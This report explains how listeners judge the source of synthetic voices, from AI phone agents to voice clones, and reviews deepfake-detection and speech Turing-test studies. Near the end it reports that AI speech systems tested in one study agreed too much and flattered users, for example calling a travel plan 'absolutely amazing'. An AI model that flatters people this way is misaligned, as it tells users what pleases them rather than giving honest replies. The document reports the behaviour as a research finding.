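# How people judge the source and agency of synthetic voices

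## What there is to judge about a voice

A synthetic voice is speech that a computer has generated or substantially altered. For most of the history of radio and the telephone, listeners could assume that a voice came from a person or a recording of one. A voice on the phone may now come from a person, a recording or an AI system, and listeners may not be able to tell which from the sound alone. Attribution here means a listener's judgement about who or what produced a voice, chose its words or is responsible for them.

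A patient due for a colonoscopy might answer the phone to a pleasant voice that asks whether she is still coming on Thursday, tells her when to stop eating, and waits for her reply. The caller could be a nurse or a machine. UC San Diego Health's *First of Its Kind AI Voice Tool Redefines GI Procedure Prep* describes a conversational AI system that phones patients before this kind of procedure and gives them instructions based on their medical records. An older kind of automated call, described in *Automated Calls Added to SMS Reminders Reduce Missed Appointments Among High-Risk Patients*, does part of the same job by letting patients confirm, cancel or reschedule.

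Suppose the patient asks, "Is this AI?" A plain yes or no would tell her less than she might think, because she could be asking any of four things:

- What is making the sound?
- Is the speaker responding to her live, or would the voice carry on regardless if she put the phone down on the table?
- Who or what chose the words?
- On whose behalf does the voice speak?

In the San Diego system, a computer makes the sound and responds live. A data scientist worked with clinical staff to turn the hospital's preparation guidelines into a structured conversation, so people wrote the advice even if software picks the next sentence. The voice speaks on the hospital's behalf, as a nurse would have.

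In *Forms of Talk*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1981) argued that the everyday word "speaker" combines three roles. The animator produces the sound and is, in that role, just "a body engaged in acoustic activity". The author selects the sentiments and the words. The principal is the party "who is committed to what the words say". In casual talk one person fills all three roles, so nobody notices them, but different people fill them when someone reads a deposition aloud or interprets a politician's speech. In *Participation*, Goodwin (2004) gives the example of a press secretary who voices words that a speechwriter composed and for which a head of state is responsible.

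Machines also raise the question of whether a response is live. Goffman used the term "fresh talk" for words that someone makes up on the spot in reply to the situation. But with recording and playback, a person can respond from moment to moment using words that somebody fixed months ago.

The principal here is the person or organisation on whose behalf a voice speaks. Agency is the capacity to choose what to say and to act on it. There is some precedent for using one word to cover both speech and action. In *Reframing Footing*, Sidnell discusses a proposal by the anthropologist Paul Kockelman to extend Goffman's roles from talk to human action generally, as part of an account of agency.

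The table gives the usual answers for seven kinds of voice.

| Kind of voice | What makes the sound? | Live response? | Who or what chose the words? | On whose behalf? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live person | A human body | Yes, from a person | Usually the speaker; sometimes a scriptwriter | The speaker or an employer |
| Recorded announcement | Playback of a human voice | No | A writer, in advance | The organisation that plays it |
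| Text-to-speech reading a human script | A computer | No | A human writer | Whoever commissioned the script |
| Voice clone | A computer imitating a particular person | Depends on what supplies the text | Anyone who can type, or a language model | Whoever runs the clone, who may or may not be the person it imitates |
| Soundboard call | Playback of recorded human clips | Yes, from a human operator | A writer composed the clips; the operator picks among them | The seller or charity behind the call |
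| Person whose accent software changes | A computer reworking live human speech | Yes, from a person | The person speaking, or a scriptwriter | The person or an employer |
| AI voice agent | A computer | Yes, from a machine | A language model, within instructions that people wrote | The person or organisation that deployed it |

No single column sorts the rows into "human" and "AI". The worker with the altered accent belongs with the voice agent if we judge by sound, but with the live person if we judge by who responds and chooses the words. Both the altered-accent and soundboard rows describe real practices. *Memorandum Opinion* (Mehta, 2017), a US court ruling on telemarketing, describes soundboard agents who answer with recorded clips and can break in with their own voices. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that the call-centre company Teleperformance has softened its Indian workers' accents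 during calls.

The answers can also change during a call. Foroudian (2026), in *Sanas Supervised AI for contact centers*, describes a product in which one human supervisor watches up to four AI-led calls and can privately guide the AI, take over a conversation, and then hand it back. If a customer on such a call asks "Is this AI?", a true answer may soon become false.

The machine's principal can also be the patient instead of the hospital. Bruce (2026), in *Patients' AI agents are coming for appointment scheduling*, reports that Emory Healthcare's chief AI officer expects patients to soon send their own AI agents to book appointments. If one of those agents telephones, the receptionist may wonder who or what is speaking.

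### How a computer produces a voice

Text-to-speech systems turn written text into speech, a process that Azzuni and El Saddik (2025) divide into three parts in *Voice Cloning*. Text analysis spells out numbers and abbreviations, predicts where the stress will fall, and converts letters into phonemes, the sound units of a language. An acoustic model then produces a description of how the speech should sound, including its prosody (rhythm, intonation and stress) and its timbre, the quality that distinguishes one person's voice from another's. Finally, a vocoder turns this description into a waveform that a loudspeaker can play. Some newer systems merge these steps, but they still don't choose the words, and they process text in the same way whether a hospital administrator or a language model wrote it.

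A voice clone is a synthetic voice built to sound like a particular person. Azzuni and El Saddik reserve the term for text-to-speech systems and distinguish types of cloning by how much speech they need from the target. In few-shot cloning, engineers slightly retrain an existing model on a sample of the person's speech lasting from a few seconds to five minutes. Zero-shot cloning needs no retraining. A component called a speaker encoder converts a short clip into a set of numbers that describe the voice, and the model can then read any text aloud in that voice. Listeners may therefore recognize whose voice a clone resembles without knowing who wrote its words. A woman who has lost her speech and types her own sentences into a clone of her old voice is their author and their principal, but she is neither when a fraudster uses the same clone to read a different script.

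Voice conversion starts from speech instead of text, and in its basic form it changes only the speaker's voice. *Robust Accent Identification via Voice Conversion and Non-Timbral Embeddings* (Bakari, Le Blouch and colleagues, 2026) uses it to put recordings into other people's voices while preserving the accent. Accent conversion changes the accent while keeping the speaker recognisable. In the system described in *Streaming Non-Autoregressive Model for Accent Conversion and Pronunciation Improvement* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2025), one component extracts the content and prosody of the incoming speech, another removes the accent and corrects the pronunciation, and a decoder rebuilds the audio using a numerical description of the speaker's own voice.

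Such a system is hard to train because recordings of one person saying the same thing in two accents are rare. Nguyen and colleagues used a text-to-speech model to generate the missing half of each pair, keeping the original speaker's voice, timing and pitch but with native pronunciation. Their converter runs about 0.8 seconds behind the speaker, which is awkward on the phone. *PHONOS* (2026), which neutralises accents to protect speakers' privacy, cuts the delay to 241 milliseconds or less. When any of these converters is used live, the voice is synthetic in the sense defined above, but a person, not an AI system, is holding the conversation.

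A voice agent is an AI system that holds a spoken conversation and may act on what it hears. Engineers have two main ways to generate its replies. The older is a chain in which speech recognition turns the caller's speech into text, a large language model writes a reply, and text-to-speech reads it aloud. Soltani and Boulianne (2026) explain in *From Metrics to Natural Dialogue* that this design is appealing because builders can reuse strong components and improve each one separately. But the chain adds delay and loses information. For example, the language model may receive the same text for a hesitant "yes" and a firm one.

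Chains have also had trouble timing their replies. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the traditional design, which waited for roughly 300 milliseconds of silence and then treated the caller's turn as over. This suits short commands but very little else, because people pause to think. A carefully tuned chain could do much better, as Google Duplex did when it phoned a hair salon and a restaurant to make bookings in a 2018 demonstration.

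The other arrangement is a single speech model, which takes in sound and puts out sound. Software first has to cut the audio into tokens, discrete units that a language model can predict much as it predicts pieces of text. According to Lu and colleagues, one widely cited scheme, Mimi, divides speech into 12.5 frames a second and describes each frame with eight codes, so ten seconds of talk become 125 frames and 1,000 tokens. The first code in a frame mostly carries what the person said, and the other seven carry how it sounded. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the company demonstrated in May 2024, made the approach famous. The *Step-Audio 2 Technical Report* (2025) calls the model a milestone because it handled speech directly, without converting it to text in between. Some single models are also full-duplex, meaning they process incoming speech while producing their own, so they can stop when a caller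 interrupts or murmur "mm-hm" without taking the turn.

Single speech models and chains differ less than they appear to on a diagram. Moshi, a single model that uses Mimi, generates text alongside its audio, and the text comes first. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compared two models that take speech directly with chains built on the same language models, and one of the two, Ultravox, behaved almost exactly like its chain. For the patient on the phone, both arrangements give the same four answers: a computer makes the sound and responds live, a model picks the words, and the hospital stands behind them. They differ more in the record they leave. A chain produces its reply in writing before anyone hears it, so a reviewer can read what the language model chose, while a single speech model need not produce any such text.

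How much agency a voice agent has is separate from how it sounds. A system with a warm, natural voice may do almost nothing, while one that can move money may sound flat and robotic. A recorded announcement has no agency. The old appointment menu had a little, since it could cancel a booking, but only by following branches set out beforehand. Kayser (2026), in *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do*, describes agents with much more. On one call they can schedule an appointment, take a request for a repeat prescription and answer a question about parking, and they pass the caller to staff if she asks for a person. Schmitt (2025), in *How far should we trust the voice of AI?*, uses "agency attribution" for people's tendency to perceive machines as independent agents once they sound and act like us. This report uses "attribution" more broadly, to include the judgement that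 the speaker is a person.

### Voices in a shared room

A phone call starts when someone answers and ends when someone hangs up, and in between both parties know that a conversation is going on. An ambient voice agent listens and may speak in a shared space without anyone first placing a call or opening a screen, so its conversations have no such clear start or end.

In a home, the familiar example is a smart speaker in the kitchen that answers anyone who asks. In a car, a navigation voice that only reads out the turns is plain text-to-speech, but an assistant that hears the driver and passengers, and changes the route when one of them wants to stop, is an ambient voice agent. Clinics are currently a borderline case. The Amazon product that Kayser describes also includes ambient documentation, the trade's name for software that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. A system that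 does this silently does not fully meet the definition, but it would if it could also speak to answer the doctor's question about a dose or offer the patient a follow-up date.

The four questions are harder to answer in shared rooms, especially the one about the principal. The hospital is plainly behind the appointment call, but an agent in the examination room might be working for the doctor, the patient, the hospital or the software company, and its voice need not indicate which. It can also be unclear who is talking to whom. Soltani and Boulianne describe a test for voice agents that treats speech directed at other people and background speech as separate cases, because each calls for different behaviour from the system. Goffman observed that a person can listen to a conversation without being a ratified hearer, one whom the participants accept as part of it. A visitor who chats in a kitchen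 with a smart speaker on the shelf has probably not accepted the device as part of the conversation.

### Getting it wrong

Listeners can mistake a machine for a person, as when our patient thanks the "nurse" and confides that she is frightened, believing that someone has heard her. They can also mistake a person for a machine, as when she hangs up on a real nurse who reads the instructions in a flat, careful voice. The first error gets more attention, but the second can leave a patient unprepared for her procedure and is unfair to the nurse.

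Researchers have also deliberately led people to mistake a human's replies for a machine's. Soltani and Boulianne draw on MEDIA, a collection of French conversations about hotel bookings. Its makers used a Wizard-of-Oz set-up, in which users believed they were dealing with an intelligent system while a human operator produced the replies.

Which error a listener has made depends on which of the four questions she was answering. A woman who hears a soundboard call and thinks "that's a recording" is right about the sound. But she is wrong if she concludes that nobody is listening, because a human operator is on the line. Similarly, a customer may correctly notice that software has processed a worker's voice but wrongly decide that he is talking to a bot. Asking people only whether a voice was "human or AI" doesn't distinguish these mistakes from simpler ones.

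People can misjudge the source of a voice while they are listening, or later, when they remember it. The later errors come from failures of source monitoring, the mental processes by which people decide where a piece of information came from. The patient might understand on Monday that an automated system is calling her, but tell the receptionist on Thursday that "the nurse said I could take my tablets". She might also say this if she had believed on Monday that the caller was a nurse and remembered that belief correctly. Telling the two cases apart requires also asking her on Monday who or what was calling.

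## Telling human speech from synthetic speech by ear

Researchers who study attribution have mostly asked people to judge a voice they have only just heard, usually from the sound alone. They play short clips of human and synthetic speech and ask listeners to label each one. Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Warning*, did this with 529 people in English and Mandarin. Listeners spotted 73% of the fakes, did about equally well in both languages, and improved only slightly after hearing a few examples. The systems that made those voices are now out of date. The percentage also means little by itself, because a listener who called every clip fake would have spotted 100% of the fakes.

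### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory distinguishes between a listener's ability to tell real speech from synthetic speech and her bias towards one answer. Suppose each clip gives her some evidence that it is synthetic, such as a flat stretch of intonation or a breath in an odd place. Real clips give some of this evidence too, because people sometimes sound flat. Across many real clips, the amounts of evidence form a bell curve. The amounts for synthetic clips form a second curve of the same width, centred higher on the scale. The listener picks a cut-off and calls every clip above it synthetic.

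Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion (c) is the distance from the midpoint between the peaks to the cut-off. Researchers can calculate both from H, the share of fakes that the listener calls fake, and F, the share of real clips that she calls fake. The function z turns a share into a number of standard deviations. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

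Put the peak for real clips at 0, the peak for fakes at d′ and the cut-off at k. The share of real clips beyond the cut-off then gives z(F) = −k, and the share of fakes beyond it gives z(H) = d′ − k. Subtracting the first from the second gets rid of k:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The midpoint lies at d′/2, so the distance from there to the cut-off is k − d′/2, which is the same as:

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A d′ of 0 means the listener can't tell the two kinds of voice apart. A positive c means she wants a lot of evidence before she calls a voice synthetic, and a negative c means she is quick to do so.

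A listener who correctly identifies 84% of the fake clips but mistakes 16% of the real ones for fakes has a sensitivity (d′) of 2 and a response bias (c) of 0. If half the clips are fake, she is right 84% of the time. A more trusting listener might identify only 50% of the fakes but mistake just 2% of the real clips for fakes. She is right only 74% of the time, yet her d′ is also about 2. She hears the difference just as well but needs stronger evidence before calling a clip fake, so her c is about 1.

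### Do people now doubt real voices more?

Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, ran an online game that anyone could join. Each round played one English clip, which had an even chance of being real. Players could replay it as often as they liked before answering "real" or "fake", and the game then showed them the right answer and a detection program's verdict. The results cover 35,532 judgements by 1,768 people, on 138 text-to-speech and voice-conversion systems. Müller and other colleagues had run the same game earlier for *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes* (2021), when 472 people took part and the game covered 13 systems.

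Accuracy on fakes hardly changed between the two games (72.9% to 71.2%), but accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more sceptical of speech in general, but no worse at hearing the artefacts of synthesis.

Their percentages don't quite support this. In 2021, H was 0.729 and F was 0.273, so d′ was about 1.21 (0.61 + 0.60) and c was almost 0. In 2026, H was 0.712 and F was 0.359, so d′ was about 0.92 (0.56 + 0.36) and c was about −0.10. Players in 2026 were slightly more likely to call a voice fake, but they were also worse at telling real voices from fake ones.

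If only the criterion had moved and d′ had stayed at 1.21, players who called 35.9% of the real speakers fake would have caught about 80% of the fakes, but they caught 71%. If only d′ had fallen, accuracy would have dropped to about 68% on both kinds of clip. Lower sensitivity therefore accounts for roughly 5 of the 8.6 points lost on real speech, and greater readiness to say "fake" accounts for the rest. On the fakes, the two changes had opposite effects and nearly cancelled out, so the share caught stayed almost the same.

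A lower d′ may reflect better fakes rather than worse hearing. Players caught 85.9% of the fakes from ASVspoof 5, a research collection, 76.8% of those from flow-matching systems and 75.4% from older sequence-to-sequence systems. They caught only 65.9% from autoregressive language models, which generate speech token by token, and 61.3% from commercial services such as ElevenLabs. (Müller also works for one such company, Resemble AI.) Measured against the same real clips, the commercial voices give a d′ of about 0.65. The detection program classified 94.5% of all clips correctly, but only about 84% of the language-model clips.

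Two features of the design make comparisons between the years unreliable. First, the game played difficult fakes more often than easy ones. It weighted each system by roughly one minus the players' accuracy on it, so a system they caught 60% of the time came up about twice as often as one they caught 80% of the time. The 2021 game used the same rule, but it had 138 systems, so there were many more hard ones to favour. Second, the real clips came from different collections in the two years. If the newer recordings sounded odder, players would have doubted them more even if the players' own judgement had not changed.

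Practice helped a little. Players got 67.0% right in their first five rounds, while those who had played more than 15 got 71.0%. Accuracy levelled off after about 20 rounds. Some of this rise may come from weaker players giving up, since only 136 people were still playing at round 50. Age and native language made little difference. People who gave themselves the top rating for IT skill scored about four percentage points higher than everyone else.

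### The other voices in the test

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found a way to change how people judge real speech within a single day. They compared two kinds of synthetic voice, both made with ElevenLabs. For the generic voices, the software invented speakers of a chosen gender, age and accent. The clones each copied one of 40 real people, using about four minutes of that person's speech. Fifty listeners heard recordings of the 40 people mixed with 40 generic voices, and another 50 heard the same recordings mixed with the 40 clones.

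The first group could tell human from synthetic fairly well, with an average d′ of 1.30. In the second group d′ averaged 0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Those listeners called 58% of the clones human, and 62% of the people. Both groups leaned towards answering "human". (Lavan and colleagues count a human voice called human as a hit. This leaves d′ alone but reverses the sign of c, so their −0.38 and −0.29 become +0.38 and +0.29 in the notation used here.)

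Listeners who heard the human recordings alongside generic voices called 81% of them human, against 62% for those who heard them alongside clones. Both groups heard the same recordings and answered the same question on the same day, 8 October 2024, so a change in public trust in audio can't explain the difference. A real voice seems more obviously real next to a mediocre imitation than next to a good one, because good imitations make people doubt all the voices they hear.

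That 19-point gap is more than twice the drop that Müller and Choong attribute to growing scepticism. Their 2026 players heard far more convincing fakes than the 2021 players, and they found out after every round whether they had been fooled. They could have learned to doubt real voices in the first ten minutes of play, whatever they believed beforehand.

Lavan and colleagues also played all three kinds of voice to a third group of 50 listeners, who called 72% of the real speakers, 70% of the clones and 39% of the generic voices human. Two-thirds of these clips were synthetic, but listeners called more of the real speakers human than in the test where clones were the only synthetic voices, so their answers didn't just follow the proportion of synthetic clips. The paper reports a d′ of 2.93 for the generic voices, but its response rates give about 0.86, so the printed value is probably a mistake.

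Recognizing a voice as synthetic was not associated with disliking it. Before anyone mentioned AI, the first group had rated how trustworthy each voice sounded on a scale of 0 to 100. The generic voices averaged 57.9 and the human ones 53.8.

Radio Ink's *Study* (2026) describes a test in which listeners had no other voice to compare with. Crowd React Media, an audience research company, ran it with 1,326 weekly radio listeners aged 18 to 45. Half heard a professional voice actor read two scripts, a station promotion and a Mother's Day reminder, and half heard an AI version of both. Nobody told them which they were hearing. Of those who heard the actor, 59% said the voice was human, compared with 55% of those who heard the AI version. The difference corresponds to a d′ of about 0.10, and with about 660 people in each group it could easily be due to chance.

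About four in ten listeners did not identify a working voice actor as human, even though they had heard no AI voice to compare him with. The question may have suggested to them that the voice could be AI, and a polished promotional read may sound machine-like. The study also used only one actor and two scripts, which limits what it can show about radio. The human and AI versions got similar ratings for credibility and likability. But after the researchers revealed the source, 48% of the people who had heard the actor thought more highly of the clip, compared with 25% of those who had heard the AI.

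It is fairly well established that people in these tests often mistake real speech for fake, but much less clear whether they do so more than they used to. Müller and Choong provide the only before-and-after comparison among these studies, and better fakes and different recordings could account for much of the difference. Playing the 2021 clips to new listeners would be a cleaner test.

### Whose voice it is, and whether it is real

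A fraudster who clones a voice usually needs the listener to recognise it as a particular person's. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested whether listeners match a clone to its speaker separately from whether they can tell that a voice is real. They used ElevenLabs to clone the voices of 220 Americans from recordings. In the matching test, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips with different words and said whether the same person was speaking in both. The instructions did not mention AI.

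The median listener answered "same" every time when both clips came from one real person, and 83% of the time when one clip was real and the other was a clone of that speaker. For two different people with similar voices, the figure was only 11%, so listeners weren't answering "same" to everything.

Another 300 people listened to two real and two AI-generated examples, then heard one clip at a time and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 67.4% of the real clips and 60.8% of the clones (d′ ≈ 0.73). People can therefore accept a clone as a particular person's voice and still have some chance of recognizing it as AI-generated if asked whether it is real.

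On an ordinary phone call, people don't try to judge whether a voice is human or synthetic. A listener who correctly recognises the timbre of her brother's voice may never ask whether he is really on the line.

Malinka, Firc and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive multiparametric analysis of human deepfake speech recognition*, show how much it matters whether listeners are asked to detect fakes. They told 31 people in the Czech Republic that the study was testing the usability of voice messages. A narrator sent each participant five WhatsApp voice messages. Each message contained three statements about a country, and the participant had to reply with the false statement. One of the five messages was a fake of the narrator's voice.

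No one reacted to the deepfake message during the game, although the researchers had asked participants in the introduction to report anything out of the ordinary. In a questionnaire afterwards, 13 people mentioned that one message had poorer sound, but only one said anything that suggested a deepfake. After the researchers explained that one of the messages was a deepfake, 83.9% identified it correctly.

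That last figure slightly overstates the listeners' ability, since finding the odd one out of five is easier than judging a single clip. The fake was also fairly crude, with 12 specialists rating its quality at 3 out of 5, which makes it more striking that listeners said nothing during the game. Many had heard that something was off but blamed the recording, because they were concentrating on the game. In most detection studies the listeners have no other task, so their scores probably overstate how often people notice a fake in daily life.

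### Differences that listeners register but don't use

Some evidence suggests that people pick up more than their answers show. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 30 Mandarin speakers while they judged short sentences. A third of the sentences were recordings of three human speakers. An open-source cloning tool generated the rest, half from a short sample of the speaker and half after fine-tuning on a longer recording. Each person judged 297 sentences, spent about 12 minutes listening to stories labelled "human" or "AI", and then judged 297 new sentences.

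Listeners were poor at picking out human speech. Their sensitivity (d′) averaged 0.38 before the training and 0.54 after it, and the improvement was not statistically significant. An unbiased listener with a d′ of 0.54 would be right about 61% of the time.

The researchers also measured how closely brain activity followed the rise and fall in the speech's loudness. They found no reliable difference between responses to human and synthetic voices before the training, but found three after it, at delays of about 55, 210 and 455 milliseconds. Yang and colleagues suggest that the auditory system had quickly adapted to subtle differences that the listeners could not yet use.

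This result is intriguing but not very solid. Two other ways of analysing the brain recordings showed little. Every participant had the training, so hearing hundreds of sentences might have produced the same change without it. The contrast between brain and behaviour is also less sharp than it sounds. For the clones made without fine-tuning, d′ rose from 0.51 to 0.76, which was significant before the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Perhaps the listeners were beginning to learn, and the brain measure was more sensitive to it.

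A listener's brain can respond differently to human and synthetic voices without the listener judging where they came from. The loudness of the human recordings fluctuated more strongly than that of the synthetic ones, at rates between about 5 and 12 times a second. The brain could follow that difference without the listener knowing what it meant.

The 12 minutes of training didn't make listeners reliably more accurate, but it clearly changed their criterion. They leaned towards answering "human" before the training and away from it afterwards. One possible reason is that the labelled stories taught them that two-thirds of the voices were AI, so it made sense to answer "AI" more often.

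Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, found a similar split using only questions. They asked 47 people to mark any stretch that sounded artificial in 20 clips of real, fully synthetic or mixed speech. The listeners performed below chance at detecting the fully synthetic speech, and labeling the source as trustworthy had no overall effect on accuracy. But their ratings of how mechanical or expressive each voice sounded differed by type of speech.

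"Below chance" needs careful interpretation because the researchers cut each clip into windows of a fifth of a second and counted how many the listener had marked. A listener who marked one robotic word in a fully synthetic clip, and concluded from it that the whole clip was fake, would score close to zero.

### Why the scores vary

*Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reviews 12 earlier studies and finds in them four possible influences on accuracy: the listener, the speaker, the content and the method of synthesis. San Segundo, López-Jareño and colleagues (2025) found in *Human perception of audio deepfakes* that these factors also combine. They played 80 clips, half of them ElevenLabs clones, to 28 Spanish and 26 Japanese listeners. The clips were in both languages and came from audiobooks and celebrity interviews. Overall accuracy was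 59%, but results varied widely.

Spanish listeners' percentages give a d′ of about 0.36 for Spanish audiobooks and about 1.31 for Spanish interviews. A likely reason for the difference is that spontaneous talk contains hesitations, laughter and half-finished words, which synthesis systems have had trouble reproducing. But the interviews always came second, so practice may also have helped.

Japanese listeners judging Japanese speech show a different pattern. They told real voices from cloned ones about equally well in audiobooks (d′ = 0.77) and interviews (d′ = 0.83), but the conversational style of the interviews made them more inclined to judge any voice real (c rose from about 0 to +0.44). As a result, they accepted 80% of the real interviews and about half of the cloned ones.

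Listeners may be unable to tell real speech from cloned speech in a language they don't know. Japanese listeners called 37% of the cloned Spanish audiobooks fake, but they said the same of 34% of the real ones. Müller and Choong found that native speakers had no significant advantage, but the non-native players in that game presumably knew some English, whereas all but one of these Japanese listeners knew no Spanish.

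The table puts the main results on the same scale. The values of d′ and c come from each study's overall percentages, so they can differ from averages of individual listeners' scores. For example, this method gives 1.11 instead of 1.30 for the generic voices that Lavan and colleagues used.

| Test | Synthetic clips called fake | Real clips called fake | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online game, 2021 | 72.9% | 27.3% | 1.21 | 0.00 |
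| Online game, 2026 (Müller and Choong) | 71.2% | 35.9% | 0.92 | −0.10 |
| Generic voices (Lavan and colleagues) | 59% | 19% | 1.11 | +0.33 |
| Clones, cleaned-up sentences (Lavan and colleagues) | 42% | 38% | 0.10 | +0.25 |
| Clones, ordinary recordings (Barrington and colleagues) | 60.8% | 32.6% | 0.73 | +0.09 |
| Spanish interviews, Spanish listeners (San Segundo and colleagues) | 71.1% | 22.5% | 1.31 | +0.10 |
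| Spanish audiobooks, Japanese listeners (San Segundo and colleagues) | 36.9% | 33.9% | 0.08 | +0.38 |

The two rows for English clones differ even though both teams used the same company's instant cloning service. One difference between the studies is how they prepared the clips. Lavan and colleagues used single sentences that people had read aloud, and removed breaths, clicks and background noise from both the human and synthetic versions. Barrington and colleagues left their recordings mostly unedited, and some of their speakers answered open questions in their own words. Listeners unanimously classified six of those recordings correctly. All six were real, and they contained plenty of "um" as well as the kinds of background noise and mouth clicks that Lavan and colleagues had removed.

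Length matters too, though its effect is hard to separate from that of speaking style. Barrington and colleagues found that people did better with longer clips and with unscripted ones, but the unscripted clips were usually longer. To try to separate the two effects, they tested 30 new listeners on 25 new clips. Median accuracy was 57% for scripted clips, 77% for unscripted ones and 83% for clips in which the speaker read out a question and then answered it, but these differences were not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that someone who doubts a caller should ask open-ended questions and keep the conversation going, which isn't possible with a recording.

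People's accounts of how they decide are a poor guide. In the study by San Segundo and colleagues, the Spanish listeners mentioned intonation 130 times and pauses 66 times, while the Japanese listeners mentioned inflection, fluency and breathing. Yet listeners treated both fluent and stumbling speech as signs of a human. Mai and colleagues had already noticed that people gave much the same reasons whether they were right or wrong.

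Knowing the speaker sometimes helps. One Spanish listener recognized a clone of a celebrity called Rosario because the "s" sounds were stronger than in her usual speech. But San Segundo and colleagues found no significant effect of familiarity among their Japanese listeners. They also describe two earlier experiments with conflicting results. In the first, from 2015, accuracy stayed around 50% even for famous voices. In a 2021 repeat with a newer cloning system, it reached about 80% for famous voices. These results don't show how well people would do with a parent or a partner, whose voice they know far better than any celebrity's.

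The share of fakes in a test affects how suspicious a listener should be. Müller and Choong and Barrington and colleagues made about half their clips synthetic, and Yang and colleagues made two-thirds synthetic. A listener who expects half the voices to be fake has good reason to suspect a slightly flat delivery. Synthetic callers may be much rarer on her home phone, and if she were just as suspicious there, she would mistake many real callers for synthetic ones.

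## Live people, recordings and AI agents in conversation

Listeners in most detection studies hear a clip and can't interact with the voice. A person on the phone can ask the voice a question, talk over it, or bring up something it said a minute ago. The voice's response gives her evidence that no clip can, though this evidence is better for some of the four questions than for others.

### What a reply gives away

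The most basic cue in conversation is whether a reply depends on what the other person has just said. Suppose a caller tells a patient to stop eating at midnight, and the patient says that she takes insulin. A nurse would adjust the instructions, but a plain recording would go on to the next one because it was made before the patient spoke.

Timing is another cue. People usually begin a turn about a fifth of a second after the previous speaker stops. That is too little time to plan a sentence, so they must plan it while the other person is still talking and predict when she will finish. They also overlap, sometimes with an "mm-hm" that lets the speaker continue and sometimes with an interruption that takes over the turn. They repair problems in hearing or understanding too. If the patient says "Sorry, Thursday?", the nurse has to work out which part of her last sentence was unclear and repeat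 only that part. People also remember earlier turns, so a nurse who heard about the insulin at the start of the call shouldn't need to ask about it at the end.

The strength of a cue as evidence that a speaker is a person depends on the chance of hearing it from a person divided by the chance of hearing it from something else. Suppose a nurse gives a sensible answer to a patient's question about insulin 95% of the time, and a recording does so by luck 1% of the time. A sensible answer then multiplies the odds of a nurse against a recording by 95. If an AI agent also answers sensibly 95% of the time, the same answer doesn't change the odds of a nurse against an agent. The patient can tell that something is responding to her live, but not whether it is a person.

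Repair and memory are also weak cues when an agent handles them about as well as people do. Timing has been a better cue, but it is weakening now that full-duplex models can stop when a caller interrupts.

### A Turing test for speech

In a Turing test, a judge tries to tell a person from a machine through conversation, usually in writing. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, ran a version for systems that take speech as input and answer in speech. They brought 28 people from ten countries and regions into a recording studio to talk with nine such systems, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3 and Claude Sonnet 4. The conversations covered everyday topics and lasted 20 to 60 seconds. For comparison, the researchers took human-to-human conversations from existing collections and recorded more with the same opening lines. In an online game using the recordings, 397 players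 made 2,968 judgements about whether the second speaker was a human or a machine.

Players called the second speaker human in 87% of the English conversations between people and 70% of the Chinese ones. The AI systems passed as human between 7% and 31% of the time. With both languages pooled, players recognised the machine in 83.6% of the AI conversations and mistook a real person for a machine in 29.7% of the human ones. That gives a d′ of about 1.51, higher than in any of the tests with isolated clips described earlier, and a c of about −0.22, which indicates a slight bias towards answering "machine". The comparison is rough because the voices differ between studies, but a conversation seems to give listeners more information than a sentence does.

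Both ends of the 7–31% range come from English, and the English figures look unreliable because they probably rest on far fewer judgements than the Chinese ones. Players recognised people 70.3% of the time overall, almost exactly the Chinese rate. If even a quarter of the human conversations they judged had been in English, the overall rate would have been about 74%. In Chinese, the systems passed as human between 10% and 23% of the time, but players also mistook three in ten of the real speakers for machines.

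Li and colleagues added a third kind of dialogue, in which both parts were scripted and text-to-speech software read them out in cloned voices. A language model adapted the scripts from real conversations or wrote new ones, with a few fillers such as "um" and "you know". Players called the second speaker in these dialogues human 36% of the time, compared with 16% for the systems that responded live. A scripted reply can seem as responsive as a live one to someone who only overhears the conversation.

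#### Why the systems sounded like machines

To find out what gave the systems away, 36 graduate students rated the conversations from 1 (machine-like) to 5 (human-like) on 18 features. Li and colleagues sorted these into five groups:

- meaning and wording, such as memory, logic, pronunciation, vagueness and the use of fillers
- delivery, meaning rhythm, intonation, stress and sounds such as laughter
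- traces of a body, such as breaths, slurred words and a natural accent
- persona, which covers flattery and a written style
- emotion, both in the words and in the voice

The systems came close to people on pronunciation and on two abilities that recordings lack, keeping track of the conversation and giving replies that follow logically from it. They did badly on rhythm and stress, rarely hesitated or breathed, and conveyed even less emotion in their voices than in their words. They also agreed too much. If someone mentioned a plan to spend five days travelling around Korea, a system might reply that this was absolutely amazing and a fantastic choice.

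The diagnosis is weaker evidence than the pass rates. Three experts who knew which speakers were machines checked the students' ratings and changed 29% of them, typically by about two points on the five-point scale. Knowing that a speaker is a machine may make flat intonation easier to hear. The list of features also began as suggestions that specialists got from GPT-4o, and it omits interruptions and the gaps between turns.

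Players who were most familiar with AI got 78.8% of their answers right, against 64.2% for the least familiar. Younger players also did better than older ones, while gender and education made little difference. Li and colleagues suggest that machines may pass as human less often as the public gets used to AI. But about two-thirds of the dialogues had a machine as the second speaker, so a player who answered "machine" every time would have scored about 67%, more than the least familiar group. People who know AI well may be better at telling machines from humans, or they may just be more inclined to answer "machine", which would also make them mistake real people for machines more often. Separate hit and false-alarm rates for each group would help distinguish these explanations.

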